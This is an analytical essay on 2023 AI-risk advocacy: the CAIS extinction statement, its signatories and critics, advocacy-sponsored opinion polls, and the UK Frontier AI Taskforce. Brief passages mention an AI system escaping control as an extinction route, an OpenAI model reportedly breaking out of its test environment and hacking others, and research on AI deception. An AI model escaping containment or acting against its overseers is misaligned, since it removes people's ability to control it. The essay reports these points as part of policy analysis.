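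The attack also affected groups that had no part in it. Fortune wrote that the attack had "renewed scrutiny" of Stop AI's earlier protests at OpenAI, even though the suspect's known link was to PauseAI's server. Many people struggle to tell the two groups apart, and some of PauseAI's supporters object to being called "anti-AI". Contrast effects depend on the public seeing a difference between moderates and radicals, which moderates have to work harder to show after an attack like this one.

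## The one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023

David Krueger, then an AI professor at the University of Cambridge, came up with the idea for the extinction statement. In April, Krueger (2023) described in *Facing ai extinction* how the White House press secretary had laughed at a question about everyone dying, and he asked why more AI experts were not speaking up. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction had been a "taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared raising it would harm their careers.

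### Drafting and circulation

Krueger wanted a single sentence instead of another long letter. Fung (2023) reported in *AI industry and researchers sign statement warning of ‘extinction’ risk* that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, credited Krueger on the day of the launch with first proposing the statement. A week later, the center's newsletter described the statement as "written by" the center. None of these accounts mentions a company or donor taking part in the drafting, but they also do not name the person who settled the final wording.

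Hendrycks told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that the center kept the statement short so that experts could sign it even if they disagreed about the specific risks or how to prevent them. A long list of possible interventions, he said, "dilutes the message". The recent pause letter had illustrated a problem with longer texts, since even some of its signatories disagreed with much of it.

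The center first showed the sentence to a few prominent AI experts, including Hinton, who had left Google that month. It then reached several of the major AI companies, where some employees signed it. The text existed before it reached the companies, which counts against the idea that they commissioned it. But Roose did not report who took it into the companies or what they said to colleagues, so his account does not rule out pressure on individuals.

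Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He had an interest in showing that the view was widespread, and private remarks are hard to check. Altman, at least, had given a similar but milder warning in public two weeks earlier, when he told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

The Future of Life Institute said it "did not develop this statement" but strongly supported it, according to AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning*. Four of its founders signed: Tegmark, Tallinn, Aguirre and Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind. The two nonprofits were allies, but this evidence doesn't show that they planned the statement together.

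The Center for AI Safety also avoided the fake signatures that had appeared on the pause letter. It says it confirmed each signature by email or through personal contact.

### Who signed, and who made the headlines

The Center for AI Safety's list, as archived on 31 May 2023, had 376 names. Most of them belonged to academics.

| Affiliation given | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University or research post only | About 257 | 68% |
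| AI company | 74 (Google and Google DeepMind 38, OpenAI 15, Anthropic 10, others 11) | 20% |
| Nonprofit or funder | About 26 | 7% |
| Other, including politicians, artists and other businesses | About 19 | 5% |

Many of the academics worked in fields far from AI, including more than a dozen physicists and astronomers, and professors of haematology, art and music. The center labeled 161 signatories "AI Scientists", and 52 of those worked for Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, counting a few professors who also held company posts. That leaves about 100 AI scientists at universities. Their signatures are the most valuable part of the list, because they knew the field and did not list an AI company as an employer.

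Newspapers mostly wrote about the other group. Roose's headline credited "Industry Leaders", and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) similarly named executives. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) attributed the statement to "industry professionals". The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) could refer to either group, and Fung's headline mentioned both.

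Editors had a good reason to emphasize the companies, since a company head who warns about his own product is more surprising than a professor who does. The center's press release had the headline "Top AI Scientists Warn", but it also encouraged this emphasis by listing the companies' chief executives first among its notable signatories. Readers who saw only the headlines would have taken the statement for an industry document, and it was natural to ask what the industry wanted. Kayser-Bril's 2026 article shows that this impression lasted at least three years.

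LeCun was the most conspicuous absentee from the launch list, because he had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. He led AI research at Meta, and no Meta employee was on the list. Musk and Bill Gates were also absent. Gates signed later, as did Buterin, the US congressman Ted Lieu and two co-founders of Musk's company xAI. The Center for AI Safety's later list also includes two Meta employees, one of whom is a director of marketing science labeled as an AI scientist. Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, called the list a "wall of shame", according to AIwire.

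The launch page gave an incomplete picture of some signatories' interests. It identified three signatories as employees of Open Philanthropy, so readers could see that a funder was involved. But it described Moskovitz only as head of the software company Asana, although his fortune financed the grants that kept the center running, and Tallinn only as a co-founder of Skype, although he had invested in Anthropic. It did not mention the center's donors. These omissions are the best evidence in the statement itself for the charge of concealment, but they are modest evidence, because a one-line affiliation leaves little room for detail and the signatories used their real names and best-known posts.

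### What one sentence gained and cost

The short text brought together people who could not have agreed on a longer one. Yudkowsky, who had refused to sign the pause letter, signed this statement alongside the heads of the companies he wanted governments to stop. He told Sullivan, in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*, that the statement sounded true whether one thought the problem was more or less under control or expected AI to kill everyone by default, and he called this "a tent large enough to include me".

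Shiri Dori-Hacohen also signed the extinction statement. She had objected when the pause letter cited her research, because her work was about present-day AI worsening threats such as nuclear war. The extinction statement was broad enough that she could sign it with that risk in mind.

Most news reports printed all 22 words of the statement. Journalists covering the pause letter had digressed into Musk's motives, false signatures and the definition of "more powerful than GPT-4", but this time they had only one claim to report. *AI 14 A Very Good Sentence*, a newsletter sympathetic to the cause, welcomed the focus on extinction at CNN and The New York Times, and the fact that "no one laughed" when a reporter raised the subject again at the White House.

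The center's newsletter claimed that the White House's attitude had changed rapidly, and cited a new federal research plan that called for work on existential risk. The plan must have taken far longer than a week to write, so the statement cannot have prompted it. British prime minister Rishi Sunak did respond directly to the statement, saying his government was "looking very carefully at this".

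The statement does not explain how AI could cause extinction, how likely that is, when it might happen or what anyone should do. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two main routes in the literature. In one, people misuse AI or have accidents with it, for example by using it to design a pathogen. In the other, an AI system pursues goals of its own and escapes control. The statement covers both routes, though they call for different precautions.

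The statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war is loose. It uses the word "alongside", which could mean equal in importance or merely on the same list. Roose's paraphrase, "on a par with", fits only the first meaning. Someone could sign whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 90%. A signature therefore shows little more than that a person thought the risk real enough to deserve serious attention from governments.

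Signatories also wanted very different policies, so an official who accepted the statement in full would still not have known whose advice to follow. Altman supported government licenses for the developers of the most advanced models. Krueger later founded Evitable, an organization that wants to end the race to build superintelligence. According to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he has suggested that the most robust method would be to stop making advanced AI chips.

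The statement also gave ordinary readers nothing to do. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centered on existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilization. Drawing on earlier evidence and a test of messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about nearer problems such as jobs, relationships and mental health. This is a fair criticism of extinction as a slogan for a mass movement, but in May 2023 the center had the narrower aim of letting experts and public figures see how many of their peers were worried.

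### Did the companies want rules that would protect them?

Altman was asking for regulation in the same month. He told the Senate on 16 May that the risks justified government intervention. The following week he and two other OpenAI executives proposed an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A licensing system can benefit large companies because they can afford lawyers and tests that small rivals cannot.

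The tech writer Alex Kantrowitz speculated that the statement might be linked to such requests, and complained that the center's funding was opaque. The Los Angeles Times added that Facebook and other social media companies had done something similar before, asking for regulation and then gaining a say in how legislators wrote it. The center did not immediately answer the newspaper's questions about its funding. Pixel Envy's *A.I. Developers Say Their Product Creates a ‘Risk of Extinction’* accused Altman of rejecting only the rules that he and his peers had not helped write.

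The statement does not mention licenses or any other rule. The Center for AI Safety left out interventions to gain signatures, but this also made it easier for the companies to supply their own. OpenAI had published its proposal a week earlier.

The list of signatories is a better answer to the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. A professor in Toronto or Beijing does not profit from a license that keeps start-ups out of the American market, and four-fifths of the signatories did not list an AI company as their employer. Pixel Envy accepted this, and thought the researchers and academics were "earnest" while the executives were not. So regulatory capture may explain why some executives signed, but it does not explain why the statement existed or why most people on the list supported it.

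When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, Hendrycks became its safety adviser for $1 a year and no equity, according to Time's *Dan Hendrycks*. He says he approached the company himself after reports that Musk was founding it. The job is poor evidence about why he organized the signatures, because it came after the statement and paid almost nothing, but critics could reasonably ask whether he could still judge xAI impartially.

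### Was the warning marketing?

A product that might end the world sounds extraordinarily powerful, which attracts investors and customers. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had made this argument in March, writing that for someone in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI "serves your marketing strategy". The statement also did not require the executives who signed it to delay a model or spend money on safety, and they kept building the technology they had warned about.

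Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with the nuclear industry, which really could cause catastrophes but always played them down. If AI companies play up catastrophe instead, Kayser-Bril thinks, it must be because such talk helps them.

The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. Companies usually play down the dangers of their products because admitting them invites lawsuits, regulation and public hostility, so admitting them anyway is some evidence of sincerity. The blogger Sean Goedecke suggests why a person who feared AI would still build it: an AI powerful enough to end humanity would also be powerful enough to save it. People who think this way may believe that the safest course is to build it first.

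That reasoning is convenient for anyone who already owns shares in an AI company, and an executive can believe a warning and still enjoy the publicity. The signatures of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei are therefore weak evidence of either danger or a marketing plan. The academics who signed are a better guide to how seriously to take the statement.

### Did it draw attention from present harms?

The most common objection was that talk of extinction distracted from harm AI was already causing. Swoboda and colleagues collected examples from the press. *Nature* argued in an editorial that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations to develop AI, weakens the case for regulation and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's conclusion that such "fearmongering narratives" are "not constructive". Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights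 Watch wanted people to focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy. Timnit Gebru saw the talk of extinction as a diversion by people who had invested heavily in AI companies.

Kayser-Bril makes the charge more specific. In early 2023 European politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the AI Act threatened the companies' profits. Official papers on AI risk, such as an American one from 2016 and a European one from 2021, had not mentioned the collapse of society. But in September 2023 von der Leyen echoed the extinction statement. Seconds later she praised voluntary rules that the industry had designed, and Kayser-Bril writes that she went on to push for a weaker AI Act.

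Hendrycks answered that societies can manage several risks at once: "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" The center backed this up in June by supporting proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group that works mainly on present harms. The proposals included making developers legally liable for harm and giving people the power to override an AI system's decisions. A liability law would apply to both copyright infringement and chemical weapons, so the two camps could support some of the same policies.

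Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the argument's causal assumptions. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they see no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer, but their point about ChatGPT is sound.

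### Testing the distraction argument

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, balancing the samples by gender and political ideology.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one on AI as a threat to human existence, one on its immediate harms and one on its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and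 how much those outcomes would matter.

If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read the extinction headlines should have become less worried about immediate harms. The third experiment repeated the main measures from the first two.

| Effect of the extinction headlines on | Scale | First result | Result in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
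| AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, not significant |
| Perceived likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May), not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Perceived impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May), borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The labels in the table account for the number of comparisons Hoes and Gilardi made, since a few of dozens of tests will look striking by chance. The headlines increased worry about existential harm by about 7% of the scale's range. Only one result was in the direction the critics predicted. In May, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, but the difference just missed the usual threshold of significance and did not recur in June.

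The June estimate is precise enough that a drop of that size is unlikely among the people sampled. But the May experiment included Britons and the June one did not, and each participant in May rated only one statement of each kind, rather than all of them as in June. Either difference could have affected the result. Across all the groups in June, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

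This is good evidence against the claim that an alarming headline makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The experiments measured the effect of a single short exposure, after a year in which many participants would already have heard the idea of extinction from AI, so they cannot show how people reacted when they first heard it in May 2023 or how months of such coverage affected them.

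The surveys also can't show much about legislators. A survey participant can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, but a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on extinction has less time for discrimination. Staff, donors and lobbyists also influence the legislative agenda, and a politician may remain worried about biased algorithms while postponing a bill about them until next year. Finding out whether that happened would require comparing hearings, amendments and budgets before and after the statement. Kayser-Bril's account of von der Leyen is the right kind of evidence, but it is a single case, and she had another reason to be lenient with the industry, because European politicians were afraid of driving it abroad.

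## Opinion polls commissioned by advocates

The Center for AI Safety launched the extinction statement with a poll as well as a list of scientists. In its press release, the center wrote that the statement "affirms growing public sentiment", because 61% of Americans believed AI threatened humanity's future. The center and the Future of Life Institute both needed officials to act, and elected officials care what voters think.

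The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that Daniel Colson founded in 2023, announced in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* that it would "both gauge and shape public opinion" and "pressure lawmakers to take action". An organization that wants to shape the opinion it measures has a reason to choose favorable questions. YouGov, a commercial pollster, carried out the institute's first surveys.

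### Who paid for the 2023 polls

The center's 61% came from an independent poll by Reuters and the polling company Ipsos. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list kept up to date until 2024, gives Ipsos's own summary that three in five Americans believed the uncontrollable effects of AI "could be so harmful" that they would risk humankind's future. According to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future*, 22% disagreed and 17% were not sure. The center presented a possible danger as a present threat, and a single poll could not show that the sentiment was growing. The Reuters story, which Daily Sabah carried, quoted Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, who found it "telling" that so many Americans were worried.

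Rethink Priorities, a think tank with ties to effective altruism, reported two surveys on the EA Forum and paid for the June one itself. Grantable's *Rethink Priorities*, a summary of tax filings, records $42.5 million in grants to the think tank from 2020 to 2024, including $6.9 million from Good Ventures. About half came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages money for many donors. Longterm Wiki's *General support of The AI Policy Institute* lists $142,000 that Jaan Tallinn gave the AI Policy Institute in 2024 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In a 2026 appeal for donations, the institute reported receiving roughly another $1.6 million from the fund over the previous year. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names Tallinn as the funder of that year's round.

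By 2024, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute was helping to pay for polls that supported that organization's cause. The AI Policy Institute's launch release does not name any donors, so journalists who relied on the release in 2023 would have known the group's aims but not who was funding it.

| Sponsor and date in 2023 | Sample | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April | 20,810 adults | A six-month pause, citing the pause letter's fears | 69% | 13% |
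| Rethink Priorities, April | 2,444 adults | A pause, with a view from each side | 51% | 25% |
| Reuters, May | 4,415 adults | AI's uncontrollable effects could risk humankind's future | 61% | 22% |
| YouGov, June | 2,000 adult citizens | The extinction statement, word for word | 55% | 18% |
| Rethink Priorities, June | 2,407 adults | The extinction statement, word for word | 59% | 26% |
| AI Policy Institute, July | 1,001 voters | The extinction statement, word for word | 70% | 11% |
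| AI Policy Institute, July | 1,001 voters | A legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |

Rethink Priorities found that 59% agreed with the extinction statement and 51% supported a pause. The AI Policy Institute found the highest agreement with the statement, but it surveyed voters rather than all adults, and did so several weeks later. Rethink Priorities' 59% is close to the figure in *Views on AI* by YouGov, a pollster with no stake in the cause. The AI Policy Institute also found the lowest support for a pause, perhaps because "legally enforced" sounds stricter. It left that result out of its launch release, where it led with 72% support for slowing AI down and promised policy findings later that week.

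### A worked example: how fast should AI develop?

The 72% became the institute's best-known finding. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% of voters preferred slowing AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up. In AI Impacts' list, those two numbers come from different questions. When the institute asked whether to slow AI down or develop it more quickly, 72% chose slower and 12% faster. When it asked whether to "go slowly and deliberately" or speed up, the answers were 82% and 8%, the pair that appears on the AI Policy Institute's homepage. The release seems to have taken one number from each question, a small error that favored the institute's case, and Axios repeated the error.

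Other organizations asked about the same subject in 2023 and offered more answer choices. Public First, a British polling company that AI Impacts thinks may have had its own agenda, included the current pace as an option. So did the AIMS survey, which the Sentience Institute runs to track attitudes to AI.

| Poll | Choices | Slower | Faster | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Agree or disagree that stopping or significantly slowing AI would be good | 62% agree | 26% disagree | 12% |
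| AI Policy Institute | Slow down, or develop more quickly | 72% | 12% | 16% |
| AI Policy Institute | Go slowly and deliberately, or speed up, after brief arguments | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| Public First | Slow, accelerate, or keep about the same pace | 33% | 11% | 39% same pace, 17% other |
| AIMS | Too fast, too slow, fine, or uncertain | 49% too fast | 2.5% too slow | 30% fine, 19% uncertain |

The question in the first row asked voters to agree or disagree with a statement. People without a firm view tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. This probably raised the 62% who agreed, which is still the lowest of the institute's three results because the statement was the strongest. If 26% disagreed with slowing AI but only 12% wanted it to go faster, at least 14% of the voters wanted neither. This group was not visible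 in the results of the second question.

Voters read brief arguments before giving the 82% answer. The arguments may have persuaded some of them, but "slowly and deliberately" is also easier to accept than "slow down". In April 2023, YouGov tested the effect of arguments more cleanly by randomly assigning 1,000 people to one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the fears raised in the pause letter, and 60% with those fears and a reply from critics. With about 330 people per version, differences that small could be due to chance, so one-sided arguments can't explain much of the support for a pause, at least with these wordings. Rethink Priorities found lower support, 51%, after telling people that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas YouGov (2023) had mentioned more than 1,000.

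The largest differences appear between polls that let people choose the current pace and those that don't. Support for slowing was 23 points lower in AIMS than in the institute's two-way question, and 39 points lower in Public First's poll. Some of that gap may have other causes, because Public First asked in mid-March, before the pause letter, and AIMS asked people to judge the present speed rather than choose a policy. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* presents AIMS's 49% alongside the institute's 72% as evidence for the same view. In every version, few people wanted AI to go faster.

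An "unsure" option can also help an advocate. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported that 56% of voters in the institute's poll supported a federal agency to regulate AI, 14% opposed it and 30% were unsure. The institute advertised this as a margin of more than three to one. In January 2023 Monmouth University had asked a similar question by telephone and found 55% in favor and 41% against. Support was almost the same in both polls, but opposition was far higher in Monmouth's, where nearly everyone took a side.

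The institute also claimed that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. It had asked how concerned they were and added together the answers "extremely" (24%), "very" (19%) and "somewhat" (33%). The only other option was "not at all", so anyone with a slight worry counted toward the 76%.

More neutral wording doesn't always make the public look calmer. The institute found 62% of voters mainly concerned about AI and 21% mainly excited. In the Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023), the 11,201 respondents could also say they were equally concerned and excited. Concern was lower, at 52%, but excitement was only 10%, so concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about five to one instead of three to one.

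### Agreement and priority

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the extinction statement, but 68% worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. The statement lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but the public ranked AI below both. In Rethink Priorities' April survey, also posted on the EA Forum, 42% picked nuclear war as the most likely cause of human extinction, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. In a YouGov poll on nine possible causes, AI ranked fifth for concern, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

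YouGov's poll also shows that naming a specific danger can raise the concern people report. When asked about the end of the human race in general, 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned, but 66% were when later asked about nuclear weapons causing it. Logically, nobody should be more concerned about one cause of extinction than about extinction itself, but a named danger is easier to picture. The 46% who were concerned about AI in the same poll were also responding to a question that named a specific danger.

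Respondents' probability estimates are even less reliable. In Rethink Priorities' poll, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 15%, above the 5–10% that Rethink Priorities cites for AI researchers, but the most common answer was about 1%. Public First asked about the next hundred years, gave respondents six options, and got a median of 1%. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) called such results "striking but misleading" and argued that people's true estimates must be well below 15% because they rank many other dangers higher.

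Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) reports that 36% of people who disagreed with the CAIS statement thought other problems mattered more, particularly climate change. Only 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* notes that some of them saw other risks from AI.

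AI Impacts found that fewer than 1% of Americans considered AI the most important political issue in 2023. The AI Policy Institute acknowledged in its launch release that AI was "less salient" than other topics, and attributed this to AI's moderate effects up to then.

### Why worry about extinction has not mobilized people

Trippenbach and colleagues argued in November 2025 that the low ranking was partly due to the message. They offered three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own experience. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after both 2023 statements. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

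In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall and ranked fifth or sixth among most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The test forces people to choose, so it shows which messages they prefer more clearly than a rating scale would. It can't show whether any of the messages would make someone sign a petition or call a legislator. The focus groups give reason to doubt it, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely thought of political action. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that their psychological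 explanations apply to AI. Several of them work for organizations that want the public to demand regulation, but much of their movement didn't welcome the finding, which makes it more credible.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 in which people reacted to messages as they heard them. The story that worked for both conservatives and liberals began with jobs, data centers, harm to children and privacy, then moved to the OpenAI model that had broken out of its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe.

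Critics of this kind of research include the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt. In her "AI Panic Campaign" series, as summarized by the technology newsletter Ben's Bites, she accuses groups such as the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory of testing messages to spread fear and win severe restrictions on AI. Message testing does show deliberate persuasion, but political campaigns and advertisers routinely do it too. The accusation fits the later tests less well, since their recommendation was that advocates talk less about extinction.

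Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns about jobs and children to produce audits, safety tests and liability rules that would also guard against catastrophe. This raises a different problem of candor, because a parent who joined such a campaign might not know that its organizers were mainly worried about extinction. The plan is public, so this is weak evidence of concealment, but few of the people the campaigns are meant to reach will read the paper.

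### What held up by late 2026

Independent polls have since confirmed the direction of the advocates' main findings. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. More than a quarter chose neither, so the question did not force people to pick a side. Majorities of both parties said "too fast", which supports the AI Policy Institute's 2023 claim that concern about AI crossed party lines.

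In a Quinnipiac University poll of September 2026, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, close to the institute's 76% in 2023. The similarity doesn't show that the institute's figure was right at the time, because AI has become far more capable since then and concern may have risen to that level. Three months before the institute's poll, YouGov had found only 46% at least somewhat concerned about extinction from AI.

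Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys in November and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. This contradicts an April 2023 estimate by Rethink Priorities, an organization close to the movement, that 48% of Americans expected more good than harm from AI and 31% the reverse. A few months before that estimate, Monmouth had found only 9% expecting more good, after describing AI as computers that can "think for themselves". Rethink Priorities published its more optimistic result, which is some evidence that it was not choosing results to suit the cause.

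The general direction of the early polls has held up better than their exact percentages, and recent advocacy polls have the same weaknesses. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, a proposal that is hard to oppose when nobody mentions a drawback. News organizations write such questions too. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* describes a 2025 Axios Harris poll in which 77% preferred getting AI right, even if that was slower, to rushing and risking mistakes. The other 23% chose rapid progress, so no respondents were counted as undecided.

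None of the three findings from late 2026 shows how AI ranks against other concerns. The best recent evidence is a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, which Trippenbach and colleagues cite. People who named important problems without prompting still put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

### Did an audience accept the warning?

By mid-2023 most Americans agreed, when pollsters asked, that AI was a serious threat, but fewer supported the exceptional measures that securitization also requires. Support for the institute's legally enforced pause fell just short of a majority, and in Public First's poll only 24% thought banning new AI research was a good idea, while 48% thought it was a bad one. Ordinary regulation was more popular. In Rethink Priorities' April survey, 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration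 regulates medicines.

The polls were partly aimed at governments and legislatures, which, unlike survey respondents, can impose a pause or pass a law. In a fundraising appeal, the AI Policy Institute says it has delivered its results directly to senior policymakers in both parties, who received them well. Policymakers may welcome a poll without changing how they vote.

Legislators who already wanted to regulate AI could use the polls to show that voters would not object, but the polls put little pressure on opponents of regulation while so few people ranked AI among their main concerns. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when the public gives an issue low priority, elites and institutions largely decide the policy. The polls therefore gave advocates a useful argument, but they still had to meet with officials to persuade them.

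## Access to the UK taskforce and the Bletchley summit, April to November 2023

In March 2023 the British government planned to leave AI mostly to its existing regulators. By November it had recruited a team of researchers to assess the most advanced AI systems and hosted the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Some of the people behind that spring's warnings worked on both. David Krueger, who had proposed the extinction statement, helped plan the team's research, and the Center for AI Safety became one of its partners.

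### From the white paper to the summit

The UK government's original approach, set out in a white paper, was for regulators to apply principles that would have no legal force at first, because ministers worried that rushing to regulate would stifle innovation. In one box, the government proposed a central team to monitor risks that no single regulator covered. It gave existential risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, as an example of "high impact but low probability" risks. A researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) found this encouraging and looked forward to advising the government on the team's work.

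| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | The government publishes its white paper |
| April | The government commits £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, and its science office starts studying advanced AI |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| June | Sunak announces the summit, and the government names Ian Hogarth as head of the taskforce |
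| 7 September | The government renames it the Frontier AI Taskforce and names its advisers and first partners |
| Mid-September | Politico Europe publishes its investigation |
| October | The Citizens publishes its report |
| 26 October | Sunak announces a permanent AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place |

The taskforce's purpose shifted toward AI safety during these months. Ministers later told the UK Parliament that they had announced the £100 million to "help the UK adopt the next generation of safe AI". Hogarth described the same money on Twitter as the largest sum any state had committed to AI safety. The government wrote on 24 May, about three weeks before Hogarth started, that the taskforce would "advance approaches to AI safety", although Politico Europe dated the new emphasis on safety to his arrival.

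### Ian Hogarth and his investments

Hogarth was a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. In April, before the government chose him as chair, he had warned in the Financial Times that a race to "God-like AI" could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". According to the UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to Sunak and the technology secretary.

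In June, Hogarth cited the extinction statement when he asked AI specialists to join him, which is direct evidence that the statement was useful to someone inside government. But he already held the same view before the Center for AI Safety published it, so the statement did not change his mind.

When the government announced his appointment, it said he would sell personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them, but it did not list the companies. He appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023), and ten days later its chair wrote to the science department to ask how it was handling his conflicts of interest. The department's most senior official, Munby (2023), replied on 19 October that the agreement with him was "commercially sensitive" and would stay private. She added that the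 department was "putting in place" measures for each of his holdings, which suggests that the work was unfinished four months into his job.

*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) records that Hogarth had owned shares in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI, all of which fell within the taskforce's scope. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera at their June 2023 value, so that he would not profit from anything that happened after his appointment, and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company that became a partner of the taskforce, although the department considered it out of scope. The register does not date the sales.

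These terms look strict, but nobody outside government could check them in October 2023, when Hogarth was preparing a summit that Anthropic, Conjecture, Faculty and Stability AI would attend. This supports the claim of concealment better than most of what critics said about the taskforce. But the department chose the secrecy, and the interests belonged to an investor, so this is weak evidence about the nonprofits.

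### Advisers, staff and partners

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven members of its advisory board in its first progress report. They included Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had led an OpenAI team working on aligning language models with human intentions before co-founding the Alignment Research Center. Three were national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and one was a doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was also Sunak's joint representative for the summit.

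Yarin Gal, an Oxford computer scientist, became research director, and Krueger worked on the research program in the run-up to the summit. The taskforce also hired people with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and the Center for AI Safety.

It announced four main partners in September:

- ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center, which had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release
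- the Center for AI Safety, which would help the taskforce reach the wider scientific community
- Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company
- the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that would help to test the social effects of AI

The taskforce expanded in the autumn and had 11 partners by 30 October (Hogarth, 2023). The new partners included RAND, Faculty, the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems might deceive people. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) also announced that it had recruited Jade Leung from OpenAI and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI who had led an ethics team at Twitter.

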